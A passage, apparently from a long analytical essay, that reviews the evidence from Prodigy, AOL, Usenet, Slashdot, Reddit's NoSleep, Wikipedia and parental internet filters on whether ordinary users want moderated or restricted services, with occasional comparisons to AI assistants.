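The timing also weakens the case that the editors caused Prodigy's decline. The company later told a court that it had stopped reviewing messages by hand long before October 1994. If so, Prodigy grew most while its rules were strictest and stalled after relaxing them. That doesn't mean strict rules caused the growth, since by 1994 Prodigy faced a much stronger rival.

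### America Online's two kinds of room

In the Wired article *Keyword*, Rose (1996) compared AOL to a suburban mall, spotless and slightly bland as long as you stayed out of the wrong chat room late at night.

AOL's public chat rooms included "the breakfast club" and member-created rooms such as "married and flirting". Anyone could browse the list of rooms and join one. Volunteer guides patrolled the rooms. Members who broke the rules got a warning, and serious offenders lost their accounts. A sidebar to Garfinkel's article reports complaints that AOL kept a secret list of words banned from public posts, including "submissive". Yet Swisher mentions a public room called "submissive men", so either the word list did not cover room names or AOL enforced it unevenly.

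AOL's private rooms were unlisted, and a member had to know a room's name to enter it. No guides monitored them, and AOL investigated only if somebody complained, which invited guests seldom did. Members could also use several screen names without identifying themselves. According to Swisher, neither CompuServe nor Prodigy had an equivalent to these rooms.

While AOL was overtaking its rivals, its supervision was cheap because it paid its large staff of volunteer guides mostly in free access. *The Dial-Up Volunteer Army* (Smith, 2021) describes a program that grew to 14,000 volunteers, who trained for three months and worked at least four hours a week. Some former volunteers eventually sued for back pay, and AOL paid $15 million to settle in 2010.

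Parents who wanted stricter limits could switch on free parental controls for their children. AOL could therefore advertise itself to families without imposing the children's rules on every adult, which Prodigy had done. Rose thought that AOL's rules made parents feel secure, while anyone who disliked supervision could open a private room.

Usage figures suggest that AOL's family image helped sell the service more than it described how people used it. In 1996 members spent about 40 million hours a month on AOL. They spent a quarter of those hours in chat and nearly half a million, or a little over 1%, in the Kids Only area. Children also used other parts of AOL, so their share of the total was larger than that.

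No reliable estimate exists of how much AOL chat was sexual. In October 1996 Rolling Stone put AOL's income from sexual chat at up to $7 million a month, assuming that half of all chat was sexual. Steve Case, AOL's chief executive, told the magazine that the true share was less than half. If he was right, sexual chat took up less than an eighth of members' time, but he had an obvious interest in a low number. The dollar figure is also doubtful. Ten million hours of chat at AOL's rate of $2.95 an hour would have brought in almost $30 million a month, and half of that is about twice Rolling Stone's total. Members' basic monthly fees may have already covered some of those hours, which would explain part of the gap.

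The private rooms were good for business. Before AOL adopted a flat rate, some people spent more than 100 hours a month online, usually in chat, and regularly paid over $300. The models described earlier suggest that AOL could leave these rooms alone without driving ordinary members away, because most people in a private room had chosen to be there. In this respect, a private room was more like a conversation with an AI assistant than anything on Prodigy's boards was.

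People used AOL's private rooms to trade child pornography. In December 1991 a television reporter told the company about it. Executives looked at examples, called the FBI, warned members and agreed to cooperate with court orders, but decided against monitoring the rooms. Case argued that Federal Express knows some of its packages contain drugs but doesn't open them all. Swisher replies that strangers could easily approach a child in a chat room, whereas a pedophile can't break into a child's phone call.

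Bad publicity did surprisingly little to keep the mass market away from AOL. In 1993, police searching for a missing boy in Maryland found that a man whose computer the boy had played with was an AOL member and had obscene photographs of children. Frightening stories about the online world followed through 1993 and 1994. Yet AOL's membership tripled in about a year, to 1.25 million by December 1994, according to figures in *AOL in December, 1994* (Slivka, 2017). It might have grown even faster without the scandals.

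### Why America Online won

A senior Prodigy executive told Swisher that AOL had 8 million members while Prodigy had faded because of the privacy of AOL's chat rooms. The executive had seen this from inside the company, but may also have been trying to win an old argument with IBM and Sears. There are at least four other explanations.

The most familiar explanation for AOL's growth is its free disks. AOL began mailing out its software in 1993 and soon had it in magazines, shops and new computers. Case told the Shorenstein Center, for its oral history *America Goes Online*, that when IBM or Time magazine supplied the software, it felt like a recommendation. All three companies handed out disks, but AOL spent heavily on recruitment. By the summer of 1996, analysts estimated that it was spending $210 to $240 for each net new member. The timing of the disk campaign fits AOL's growth, and the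 disks reached the newcomers who made up most of that growth. They don't explain as well why members stayed. In one quarter of 1996, 2.1 million people joined AOL and 1.4 million quit.

Price is a poor explanation for AOL's lead. At the end of 1994 nearly every service charged a basic fee of about $10 a month. AOL's fee covered five hours, and each further hour cost $3.50, so a person who spent 20 hours online in a month paid $62.45. Two years earlier Prodigy had been charging $14.95 for its monthly subscription. AOL was already far ahead when it introduced unlimited use, at $19.95 a month, in December 1996, and CompuServe and Microsoft's new service had done so earlier.

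The flat rate increased how much people used AOL. Members spent 45 million hours online in September 1996 and 102 million in December, which was more than the network could handle. People would change services when theirs stopped working. Prodigy reported a substantial rise in subscriptions in the first two weeks of January 1997, while AOL's customers were getting busy signals.

Ease of use is a stronger candidate. Case said his designers aimed for something his mother could use. Walter Mossberg of the Wall Street Journal compared Prodigy with AOL in about 1992. He found Prodigy slow and confusing and called AOL "the sophisticated wave of the future". About a year earlier, Card had praised Prodigy for the simplest interface he had seen for beginners, but he wasn't comparing it with AOL.

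The last of the four is that AOL opened itself to the internet. In 1993 it linked its members to Usenet, a huge collection of public discussion groups. It began to offer fuller internet access in 1995, and its membership more than tripled in the year after that. However, Garfinkel reports that Prodigy, which finished last, was the first of the three to offer the World Wide Web.

Chat still seems to have mattered a lot. Brian Henley, whose golf site drew 8,000 to 10,000 visitors a day on AOL and about as many on the web, told Rose that web visitors were often just passing through, while some AOL visitors came back to talk every night. Prodigy had stayed out of chat to keep its service family-friendly, and its editors, who needed hours to approve a message, could not have screened live conversation anyway. The lack of chat was probably the most expensive consequence of Prodigy's rules. The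 company could withstand losing a few thousand angry collectors, but it couldn't sell the product that made many AOL members stay.

That supports offering chat, but only partly supports leaving it unwatched. AOL's public rooms had guides and were popular too, and nobody published separate figures for the private ones. Light control also didn't save the other companies. GEnie seldom deleted anything and had fallen to 20,000 members by 1996, when CompuServe was losing 10,000 a day.

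Most likely, disks and easy software brought newcomers to AOL, and chat kept enough of them paying. The evidence that moderation attracted ordinary users is mixed. AOL won the mass market as a supervised service, but Prodigy, the most heavily supervised of the three, lost it. If stricter rules had attracted ordinary users strongly enough to outweigh everything else, Prodigy should have kept its lead.

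### The web and broadband

Commentators began predicting AOL's death almost as soon as the web became popular. Late in 1996 Rose cited a survey in which nearly half of connected American households used a plain internet provider and only 35% used an online service such as AOL. Six months earlier the proportions had been reversed. But the online population was growing so fast that AOL could lose share and still add members. In 1998 it took over CompuServe's subscription business, and by January 1999 it claimed 15 million users in the United States, according to Internet News' *AOL, CompuServe Reach 3 Million International Subscribers* (1999). It eventually passed 30 million.

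AOL lost publishers to the web before it lost many of its customers. The theater magazine Playbill had to run separate forums on AOL and Prodigy, and readers on one couldn't talk to readers on the other. In 1997 it closed its AOL channel and built a website that anyone could visit. The Nation's *America Online* describes this as typical, and says that the number of websites grew from 23,500 in 1995 to more than 2 million by 1998. People were increasingly finding new inventions on the web as well as things to read, and AOL's own channels seemed to offer little by comparison.

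AOL's chat rooms emptied as the volunteers left. The company earned most of its money from dial-up access, which became a handicap as broadband spread, and it never built a successful high-speed business. By 2004, 39% of American internet users had broadband at home, and those who bought it from a cable or telephone company no longer needed AOL to get online. AOL had also merged with Time Warner in 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, and many of its advertisers were startups that soon collapsed.

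Rules about what members could say had almost no part in AOL's fall. Playbill's complaint does support openness in Zittrain's sense, because a publisher on the web could reach everybody without a separate deal with each online service. But customers who left AOL for cable modems mostly wanted speed, so AOL's fall is weak evidence that users will leave a restricted product for a permissive one.

### Stratton Oakmont and Section 230

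In October 1994 an unidentified user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud. The brokerage sued Prodigy for libel while AOL was overtaking the service.

American libel law distinguished between publishers and distributors. A newspaper that printed a libel was as responsible as the person who wrote it, while a bookstore was responsible only if it knew, or had reason to know, what was in the book. In an earlier case, *Cubby v. CompuServe*, a federal court had decided that CompuServe resembled the bookstore. CompuServe had hired a contractor to review, edit and delete material in the forum concerned, but it helped CompuServe's case that it had no chance to see the offending newsletter before it went up. Quartz (2026) therefore simplifies a little when it explains the difference between the cases by saying that CompuServe made no attempt to moderate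 as Prodigy did.

Prodigy argued that members now posted 60,000 messages a day, far too many to read in advance, and that it had stopped trying. The opinion, which Computer underground Digest (1995) reprinted in full, gives the reasons this argument failed. Prodigy offered no documents to prove the change. It still scanned messages for offensive words, published guidelines on taste, and used "Board Leaders" who could delete posts. It had also boasted about its standards in national newspapers, with the words "We make no apology".

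In May 1995, Judge Stuart Ain ruled in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that Prodigy was a publisher. He found that its "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" had exposed it to more liability than services that made no such choice. He did not decide whether the posts were libelous.

The ruling made imperfect moderation legally risky. Suppose one message in 100,000 was libelous and slipped past the software and the Board Leaders. With 60,000 messages a day, Prodigy would have published about four libels a week and been liable for each. A service that never reviewed its boards would have been liable only for libels it had reason to know about, so the safest legal course was to stop moderating.

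Ain foresaw this objection and rejected it, writing that it wrongly assumed the market would not pay a service for its extra control and risk. If families wanted a supervised service, he reasoned, they would pay enough to cover the lawsuits. Nobody had time to test this unusually demanding form of the moderation claim. According to The Ethical Spectacle, Prodigy settled within months with a written apology and said that no money had changed hands.

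In February 1996 Congress removed the penalty by passing Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of its users' posts. A separate clause protects services that in good faith remove material they consider objectionable. The Supreme Court struck down the act's restrictions on indecent speech in 1997, but Section 230 survived.

AOL had passed Prodigy before the judge ruled, so the lawsuit can't explain why Prodigy lost. Section 230 matters more for the later evidence, because from 1996 it let American services tighten their rules without becoming liable as publishers for every post they missed. But the law gives the same protection to services that remove nothing, so it can't by itself explain why nearly all the large ones went on to moderate.

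## Usenet and the moderated forums that followed

The companies that owned Prodigy, CompuServe and AOL could delete messages and close accounts. Nobody owned Usenet, the collection of discussion groups that AOL opened to its members in 1993 and 1994, and most of its groups had no moderator. Even so, Morris (1993), in *E-mail editors*, cites a 1992 estimate that as many as 2.5 million people read it regularly, while Prodigy claimed 1.75 million members that October. The comparison slightly overstates Usenet's appeal, because most of its readers got it free through a university or an employer. But Usenet is the best case in this history for studying what happens to a large service with little moderation.

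### How Usenet worked

Three graduate students in North Carolina designed Usenet in 1979, and one of them describes how it worked in *Netnews* (Bellovin, 2023). A user wrote a post on a computer that many people at a university or company shared. That computer telephoned others and passed on any new posts, and each of those did the same with its own neighbors. Every post had a unique number, so machines could discard duplicates. It also carried a list of the machines it had passed through, and no machine sent it back to any of them. A post could reach every site that wanted it within a few days, without a central server.

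Usenet posts went into groups such as rec.autos.vw, which was about Volkswagens. Each site's administrator decided which groups to carry, so the administrators of the busiest sites, whom users half-jokingly called the Backbone Cabal, could stop a group from spreading far. *UseNet and Democratization* (Ford, 2026) recounts how the Cabal reorganized the groups in 1987 and introduced votes on new ones. When the Cabal turned down groups about sex and recreational drugs, Brian Reid and John Gilmore set up a rival category called alt, in which anyone could start a group without a vote. The Cabal could decline to carry alt groups, but enough other sites carried them for the groups to spread. By 1993 the alt.sex groups were by far the most popular on Usenet, according to Morris.

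When someone posts to a moderated Usenet group, the news server emails the message to the moderator instead of publishing it, according to *Moderated Newsgroups*, a guide from the Big-8 Management Board, which makes policy for Usenet's main categories. If the moderator approves the message, it gets an extra line in its header and then circulates like any other post.

Morris counted about 151 moderated groups among more than 1,500. Only about 70 of them seemed to edit submissions, and 33 of those groups' moderators completed a survey. They accepted between 75 and 100% of submissions, and most accepted nearly everything. One described the role as "a conduit, not a filter". The moderators were unpaid and spent a little under five hours a week on the work.

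Elsewhere the controls were mostly informal. A reader could set up a killfile, a personal filter that hid posts by chosen authors. The designers knew that users would need a secure way to prove who they were, but left it out because they didn't know how to build one. They relied instead on manners and on early users having accounts at universities and research laboratories, where somebody senior could speak to them about their posts. When Bellovin joined Bell Labs, a manager three levels above him greeted him by mentioning his "flames", or angry posts. Even then, a neo-Nazi posted to various groups, and a man who claimed to be an officer of a pro-pedophilia organization posted to one about raising children until hostile replies made him stop.

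Usenet's good years are therefore weaker evidence for unmoderated services than they first appear. Its early users had something to lose by behaving badly.

### The September that never ended

Every fall, new students arrived on Usenet, broke its customs, and learned them within weeks from the users who greatly outnumbered them. AOL began giving a test group of subscribers access to Usenet in September 1993 and let in all of its subscribers in March 1994. These newcomers arrived all year round. Vice's *It's September Forever* quotes a post by a user named Dave Fischer, who wrote that September 1993 would "go down in net history as the September that never ended". "Eternal September" became the usual name for newcomers overwhelming a community.

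Fischer later called his memories of an enlightened early Usenet "mostly heavy rose-tinting and confirmation bias" (Boing Boing, 2015). He added that people inside an elitist clique often think they are in a welcoming community. Complaints about the influx came from existing users, so they are poor evidence of what the newcomers thought of Usenet.

The second shock was deliberate. On April 12, 1994, two Arizona lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their help with the US "green card" lottery in about 5,500 groups (Ford puts it at roughly 6,000). Usenet let people send a single post to several groups, and most reading programs showed it only once. The lawyers' program posted every copy separately, so someone who followed 20 groups saw the ad 20 times. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, angry replies repeatedly crashed the computer that handled the lawyers'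 email, and their access provider closed the account after three days. The couple said the ad earned them more than $100,000, and they started a company to do the same for others.

When they ran the program again in June, a Norwegian programmer, Arnt Gulbrandsen, wrote his own program to forge cancellation requests for the ads. The forgeries worked because Usenet couldn't check who had sent a message, which had also left it open to spam. In Techdirt's view, this helped to establish that blocking and removing spam was acceptable. Volunteers and access providers had begun to moderate Usenet, making up the rules as they went.

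### Why people left

Ford, who teaches a course on technology and democracy, thinks spam was decisive in Usenet's decline. Once people saw that anyone could reach every group for free, finding worthwhile posts took more effort each year, until many readers gave up. He gives the web at most a minor role, because it was still tiny in 1994. He warns that his account is based on his own experience and may be biased. Bellovin puts more weight on the alternatives. AOL was easier for ordinary people to get, and web chat rooms and later social networks were often easier to use. Usenet also carried more traffic than most sites could handle or readers could follow.

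The size of the web in 1994 can't settle the argument, because much of the decline came later. Bellovin dates Usenet's eclipse to the late 1990s, when the web had millions of sites. Ford points out that the number of books with "UseNet" in the title peaked in 1995, but publishers may have moved on to the web like everyone else. His better evidence is his claim that people went to mailing lists first. These were no faster than Usenet, but they had a list of members and often a moderator. Ford gives no counts, but if most of the people who left did go there first, moderation probably mattered more to them than convenience.

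Usenet became expensive to carry because it copied every post to every site. That made sense when its designers expected one or two posts a day, but in a single week of March 1993, users posted 174,802. Later they used Usenet to share music and video, much of it pirated, and by February 2023 one commercial provider reported a daily volume of 196 tebibytes. A site would need a connection running at about 20 gigabits per second around the clock to receive it all. AT&T dropped its Usenet service in 2009, and Google, which hosted the largest public archive, stopped carrying new posts in December 2023.

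But a provider could always choose which groups to carry, so it could have dropped the files and kept the discussions, which take up very little space. When a company dropped everything, the likely reason is that too few customers still wanted the discussions. Cost and lack of moderation also overlap as explanations, since a moderator could have kept the files out of a discussion group.

Comparing moderated groups with unmoderated ones would help, because both kinds ran on the same network and competed with the same web. Morris's survey allows only a crude comparison, from just before AOL's members arrived. The typical moderated group received 10 to 20 submissions a week. The average across all groups was about 117 posts a week, or about 32 if there were already as many groups as Canter and Siegel later found. The moderated groups were probably quieter, but a few very busy groups can raise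 an average, and small specialist groups may have been more likely to want a moderator. The figures can't show which kind kept its members longer.

A group that was filling with spam also couldn't easily become moderated. The Big-8 Management Board opposes such conversions because some servers would apply the change and others wouldn't, leaving members unable to see one another's posts. People who wanted a moderator usually had to start a new group or go elsewhere, which fits Ford's account of the move to mailing lists.

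Usenet is fairly good evidence that a large open forum needs some way to remove spam. It is much weaker evidence that such a forum needs to remove offensive or sexual material, because a great many readers chose to read alt.sex, while hardly any wanted the green card ad in a group about knitting.

### Sharing out the work

The web forums that replaced Usenet kept its topics and threads, but each had an owner who could hide or delete posts. Hiring editors to read everything, as Prodigy had done, was expensive, so several sites gave much of the work to their users.

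Slashdot, a technology news site with about a third of a million visitors a day in 2003, gave every comment a score from –1 to 5. Most comments began at 1, and anonymous ones at 0. The software picked users with good records and gave each of them five points to use within three days. Each point raised or lowered a comment's score by one and added a label such as "Insightful" or "Troll". Other users then marked samples of these ratings as fair or unfair, which influenced who got points in future. Slashdot's practice was to hide low-scoring comments by default rather than delete them. Readers could change this setting, so the scores worked partly as a filter that each reader controlled.

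Lampe and Resnick's *Slash(dot) and Burn* analyzed two months of Slashdot's logs from the summer of 2003, covering 489,948 comments. More than 24,000 people had submitted ratings, and paid staff gave only 2.4% of them. Users who checked the ratings called 92% of them fair overall and 77% of the negative ones fair.

The system was slow, though. A typical discussion was half over in about three hours, and more than 40% of the comments that reached a score of 4 took longer than that to get there. Many mistakes also went uncorrected, as other users reversed only 40% of the negative ratings that at least two thirds of the checkers thought unfair. Users tended to overlook late comments, rating 59% of the first fifth of comments on a story but only 7% of the last fifth.

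Lampe and Resnick's figures are good evidence that thousands of volunteers can apply a broadly shared standard. The 92% figure is a little circular, because people earned the right to rate partly by writing comments that earlier raters liked, so someone with unpopular tastes would seldom have received any points to rate with. Lampe and Resnick also left the question of whether the ratings kept good writers or drove away bad ones to later research, so their study can't show that moderation made Slashdot bigger.

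NoSleep, one of Reddit's many user-run forums, is a closer parallel to Usenet's September. It publishes horror stories, and its members must treat every story as true, so even telling an author "nice story" breaks the rules. On May 7, 2014, Reddit began subscribing all new users to NoSleep automatically. The forum had 240,000 subscribers, and that number doubled in less than a month.

Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, interviewed 12 members, who mostly thought the forum had come through well. The members gave much of the credit to the dozen or so moderators, who agreed on their approach in a private forum and enforced the rules consistently. Ordinary members helped by voting down comments that spoiled the illusion until Reddit hid them. Software caught simple violations and limited each writer to one story a day. The comment box displayed a reminder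 of the rules, and newcomers who broke one could often fix their post and resubmit it.

Some members lost out when, after the influx, the moderators tightened the rule that stories must be believable, which shut out demons and vampires. One writer told Kiene and colleagues that he now contributed less. He was the only former active member they managed to interview. Almost all of the twelve interviews were with people who had stayed, so they could hardly show how many others had left.

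*Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) avoided that problem by examining more than 45 million comments from ten forums, including NoSleep, that Reddit had added to its automatic list in 2013 or 2014. Reddit's administrators typically made that decision, so the additions work as a natural experiment. The average comment's score (votes in favor minus votes against) fell by about a third of a point around the change, then rose to about a third of a point above its old level. Complaints about bad posts became slightly rarer. Scores were 0.6 points higher in months when a forum's moderation was unusually heavy, with more than about 10% of comments deleted.

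Kiene and Hill (2017), in *Testing Our Theories About Surviving an "Eternal September"*, welcomed the results from the ten forums as support for their NoSleep findings, and credited strong moderation and voting. The results count against the idea that a flood of newcomers always ruins a forum, but they are weaker evidence that moderation and voting were the reason. A larger audience casts more votes, which can raise scores even if the comments are no better. All ten forums had voting, so comparing them can't show that voting helped. Moderators also chose when to delete more, and the forums where they did may already have been better run.

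Subscriber growth also hid large differences in how many people took part. After an initial jump, the number of people commenting on NoSleep each month grew by only 8% over the next year, while the number on a forum for charts and graphs tripled. NoSleep's strictness may have slowed its growth. But the forum about books lost 9% of its commenters, and there may just be a limited number of people who want to write comments pretending a horror story is real.

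### Wikipedia's lost newcomers

Wikipedia also had a flood of newcomers between 2004 and 2007. It maintained its quality, but the number of active editors peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then fell for years. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) attribute part of the decline to how Wikipedia's editors had responded to the newcomers.

Anyone could edit a Wikipedia article, and other editors could undo the edit. As the volume of edits grew, volunteers wrote programs that undid obvious vandalism automatically, and tools that let a person reject an edit and send a ready-made warning with a click or two. By late 2007, more than half of new users got their first message from one of these tools, and by mid-2008, 75% did. ClueBot NG, the busiest of the automatic programs, eventually removed more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month,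 half of them within five seconds.

Halfaker and colleagues examined newcomers' first editing sessions on Wikipedia and identified those who seemed to be trying to help. These people made up a steady share of newcomers, so a drop in good intentions can't explain why so many edits were rejected. Newcomers counted as having stayed if they edited again between two and six months later. As Wikipedia rejected more of the well-meaning newcomers' edits, fewer of those newcomers stayed. Individuals whose edits were rejected were less likely to stay than others, and a rejection made with one of the tools reduced their chance of staying more than an ordinary rejection did.

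The link between rejection and leaving is a correlation. Even earnest newcomers can write bad edits, and perhaps those whose edits were rejected would have given up anyway. Wikipedia may also have needed fewer people because it was nearly finished. Halfaker and colleagues reply that only 14,072 articles, or 0.36%, were rated "good". That answers only part of the objection, because the easy articles may have been done while the hard ones remained. Still, this is better evidence than we have from Usenet, because the rejections, the tools and the departures all increased together, and rejection was also linked to leaving among individual newcomers.

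Wikipedia's readers may well have benefited from the same changes, since vandalism stayed visible for less time. The moderation claim concerns ordinary users, and most people who use Wikipedia never edit it, so stricter control could have pleased the majority while driving away contributors. A private AI assistant has no similar majority who benefit from its restrictions, and a user it refuses is in much the same position as a newcomer whose edit has just been removed.

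### Rules that people can predict

How much a service removes is a poor guide to whether users tolerate its moderation. Several NoSleep moderators who also worked on other Reddit forums said its rules were the strictest they had seen. Orson Scott Card estimated that Prodigy rejected almost 8% of messages, well within the range that Usenet's volunteer moderators reported. Yet Prodigy's members revolted, partly over email charges and partly over editing that seemed arbitrary to them.

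The services that people tolerated were easier to predict. NoSleep's moderators applied their odd rules consistently, and one member said a moderator's corrections had taught her how to take part. On the Usenet group soc.feminism, a moderator who thought a post needed changes returned it with comments, and the poster could revise it or appeal. Wikipedia's newcomers, by contrast, got a form letter and a large body of rules they'd had no chance to learn.

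The case for giving users influence over the rules is weaker. Slashdot's users rated individual comments, but its staff had designed the system. NoSleep's members could hide a comment by downvoting it, but the moderators wrote the rules. Users of Usenet's moderated groups had no formal power. According to the Big-8 Management Board's guide, "nobody" can force moderators to obey their own group's charter. Some moderators did poll their readers, and an unhappy reader could try to start another group.

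Wikipedia might have been the test, because newer editors there did lose influence. Halfaker and colleagues found that the community increasingly rejected changes to its official rules, especially those from newer editors. They suspected that this also made well-meaning newcomers less likely to stay, but their evidence covers which rule changes were rejected, not who left. First-time visitors rarely want to change policy, so having an edit undone by a machine seems a likelier reason to leave.

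The record somewhat favors moderation that users can predict and correct, but it offers little evidence for or against letting them write the rules. These cases are not a proper test, because nobody ran the same forum under clear, strict rules and then under vague, lenient ones. An assistant could copy some of what NoSleep did by explaining which part of a request was the problem and inviting the user to change it. Copying the rest would be harder, because a newcomer to NoSleep could read hundreds of acceptable comments before writing one, while someone using an assistant sees nobody else's requests and may discover its limits only by exceeding them.

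## Parental filters: who uses them and what they stop

Demand for restriction is easier to study with parental filters than with moderated forums, because each household has its own filter and can usually turn it off. A forum's moderators set one level of strictness for everyone, so membership figures can't show how many people wanted it. If ordinary people want a restricted internet, at least for their children, many should use a free filter when offered one.

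### How a filter decides

The simplest filters search a web address or the text of a page for forbidden words. They work on pages that nobody has reviewed, but they also flag harmless words that contain forbidden ones, as Prodigy's software did with "pussywillows." Other filters use lists. A company sorts websites into categories such as gambling or pornography, and the filter blocks every site in the categories the parent picks. A new site gets through until somebody classifies it.

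Iain Wood of TalkTalk, a British internet provider, described his company's filter in evidence for the House of Lords Communications Committee's *The Internet* (2018). TalkTalk had preselected six of the filter's nine categories for blocking, including dating, gambling and pornography, because it considered them wrong for any child. Parents decided whether to block the rest, such as games and social media. The filter worked on key terms, and Wood admitted that it could both block harmless material (*overblocking*) and let through material it was meant to stop (*underblocking*).

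What a filter covers depends on where it runs. Software on a child's laptop still works at a friend's house but doesn't cover the child's phone. A filter on the home broadband connection covers every device on it, but not a phone on a mobile network. Schools and libraries run filters on their own networks, and users can't change the settings.

An internet provider can block a site by discarding traffic to its numerical address. Unrelated sites sometimes share an address, so this can also block harmless ones. Encryption usually hides the content of pages from the provider, so a home filter can block or allow an entire AI assistant but can't remove a single answer. Finer controls, such as a teenage mode, have to come from the company that runs the assistant.

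### Britain's pre-ticked box

In July 2013 Britain's four largest fixed-line providers, BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media, agreed with the government to offer new customers a filter for the whole home. Wood said that the four companies reached 90% of British homes. According to SCL's *Ofcom Report on Internet Safety Measures* (2014), customers setting up broadband saw an explanation of the filter next to a pre-ticked option to use it. The official term for this was an "unavoidable choice".

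Most customers declined the filter. The table gives Ofcom's figures for new customers in 2014, from ISPreview's *UK ISP Adult Internet Website Blocking Report Finds Limited Take-up* (2014), and for all customers in June 2015, from ISPreview's *UK Home Broadband ISP Users Shun Adult Internet Content Filters* (2015). Both sets of figures include households without children.

| Provider | New customers, 2014 | All customers, June 2015 |
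|---|---|---|
| BT | 5% | 6% |
| Sky | 8% | 30–40% |
| TalkTalk | 36% | 14% |
| Virgin Media | 4% | 12.4% |

Virgin Media's 4% probably understates demand for its filter. TechRadar's *New UK broadband customers rejecting Cameron's porn blocker* reports that engineers installed most of the company's new connections, and that the company believed the engineers often clicked past the filter screen. Virgin Media estimated that only about 35% of new customers got the choice. If the 4% is a share of all new customers, about 11% of those who got the choice accepted the filter. Other customers signed up later. Choose's *Few opt in to use ISP parental controls* reports that 87% of the people signing up for Virgin Media's controls were existing customers.

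TalkTalk is harder to explain. It had offered a filter since 2011, and ISPreview reports that take-up was 20% before the company made customers choose whether to use it and 36% afterward. Its reputation for filtering may have attracted parents, or its setup screen may have been more persuasive. But only 14% of all its customers had the filter on in June 2015, so its newest customers were unusual even within TalkTalk.

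### Sky changes the default

Sky's figure rose because in January 2015 the company began emailing customers who had joined before the filter existed and turning it on for anyone who didn't respond. Fewer than 5% had engaged with earlier emails asking existing customers whether they wanted the filter. When someone in the house first tried to open a blocked site, the account holder could change the settings or switch the filter off.

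That July, Sky (2015) reported that about 70% of these customers had kept the product and that only 27 had phoned for help with it. The product also blocked malicious software and fraudulent sites, so keeping it didn't always mean restricting what children could see. In a December post about moving to "default on", Sky (2015) reported that 62% used parental controls, compared with 5 to 10% where providers only asked customers whether they wanted them. Ofcom's figure of 30 to 40% for Sky is lower, presumably because it also covers newer customers, whom Sky had so far only asked.

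Roughly 5 to 10% of Sky's customers wanted a filter enough to turn it on, about 30% disliked it enough to turn it off, and the other 60 to 65% ended up with whatever Sky chose for them. This split is approximate because the 5 to 10% comes from other companies, but Sky's own earlier emails didn't get a larger share of customers to turn the filter on.

The age settings also suggest that most people who kept the parental controls did not adjust them. A speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Debate* (2016) said that 61% of Sky's existing customers had chosen the setting for age 13, while 8% had the setting for age 18 and 1% the stricter PG. But age 13 was the daytime level that Sky was about to make standard for new customers, so it was probably the default for existing customers too.

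Fewer than a third of British households include dependent children, so unless Sky's customers were very unusual, many of the homes with parental controls had no children. The adults there may never have seen a blocked page, or may not have minded.

Sky's explanation was that customers valued filtering but missed the chance to turn it on because they were in a hurry or didn't trust pop-ups. That is probably true of some parents. But a provider that left the filter off for everyone who ignored an email could just as fairly claim that its customers wanted an open internet.

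Sky didn't say whether anyone joined or left because of the new default. The lack of protest suggests that few people left, but anyone who objected could turn the filter off in a few clicks. Users of a restricted assistant often can't turn off its restrictions, so its provider shouldn't expect as little protest.

### Australia gives filters away

Australia had already tried offering families free filters. In August 2007 John Howard's government launched NetAlert, a heavily advertised program that let any family download filtering software or order it on disk. Howard lost the election that November, and early in 2008 the new communications minister, Stephen Conroy, announced that Australians had taken about 144,000 copies and that only about 29,000 were still in use.

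If Conroy's estimate was right, four out of five households that got the filter had dropped it within months. He had a reason to call the program a failure, because his party wanted a law requiring internet providers to filter everyone's connection, a plan it gave up in 2012. Still, 144,000 copies is a poor result in a country of 21 million people. Price can't have been the main obstacle. Families that wanted the software had to hear about it, install it and put up with it, whereas Sky's customers got filtering without having to do anything.

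### What parents do

Parents use filters more than households in general. In Ofcom's separate surveys of parents of children aged 5 to 15, the share using a filter on the home connection rose from 21% in 2014 to 26% in 2015, 31% in 2016 (Ofcom, 2016) and 37% in 2017 (ISPreview, *Ofcom Reveals UK Attitudes Toward Network Level Filtering by ISPs*, 2017). It was about a third in the survey that ISPreview (2019) covered. Sky's change of default may explain some of the increase, but parents can only report a filter they know about, and in 2015 only 57% knew that these filters existed.

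In 2015 about half of the parents who didn't use filters said they preferred to talk to their children or supervise them in other ways, and four in ten said they trusted them. Among parents who did use a filter, 97% found it useful, but those who found it useless would probably have turned it off and so wouldn't have been counted.

American figures look higher because they cover more kinds of control. In *Connected and Protected* (2025), a survey of 1,000 parents and 1,000 children, the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI) found that about half of parents use formal parental controls. The survey covered seven kinds, including web filters, time limits and spending limits (Fortune, 2025). A later FOSI survey found that families were more likely to have household rules than technical controls for every type of device.

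LSE's *The EU Kids Online 2026 comparative study* (2026) reports that European parents increasingly rely on technical controls. It also reports that half of children have parents who talk to them about what they do online, down from 66% in 2020.

A sizable minority of parents, then, will set up restrictions without being pushed. This supports part of Microsoft's bet on an assistant that parents trust. It is much weaker evidence that adults want a restricted assistant for themselves, because these parents were choosing for their children.

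### Fifteen households to protect one child

*Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (Przybylski and Nash, 2018) is the most careful attempt to find out whether filters work. Its analysis begins with a 2010 survey of children aged 11 to 16 and their caregivers in 25 European countries, which gave usable data from 13,176 pairs. Interviewers asked the caregivers whether they blocked or filtered any types of website. The children reported on paper, in a sealed envelope, whether in the past year they had seen online images or video of nudity, of someone's private parts, of people having sex or of violent sex. Some of what they reported may have been health information or mainstream films for adults.

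Of the 9,671 children without a filter, 2,240 had seen at least one of these things, which is 23.2%. Of the 3,063 with a filter, 505 had, which is 16.5%. Przybylski and Nash turned this gap into a "number needed to filter", adapted from a measure that doctors use to judge treatments. It is the number of households that would have to use a filter for one fewer child to see such material, and it equals 1 divided by the difference between the two risks:

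1 / (0.232 − 0.165) = 1 / 0.067 ≈ 15.

In 15 typical households without filters, three or four children would see something sexual in a year. With filters, two or three still would, so 15 households would have to use filters to prevent one child from seeing it. Przybylski and Nash would call filters practically useful only if that number were below 10, and filters did not meet that standard. For single kinds of material, the number of households ranged from 17 for nudity to 77 for violent sex.

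A threshold of 10 households per child protected is too strict when the material is rare. Only 3.7% of the unfiltered children had seen violent sex, so even a perfect filter would have to be installed in 27 households to protect one child. The overall result also sounds better in relative terms, since children with filters were 29% less likely to have seen any of the material. Many parents would think that reduction worth installing free software for.

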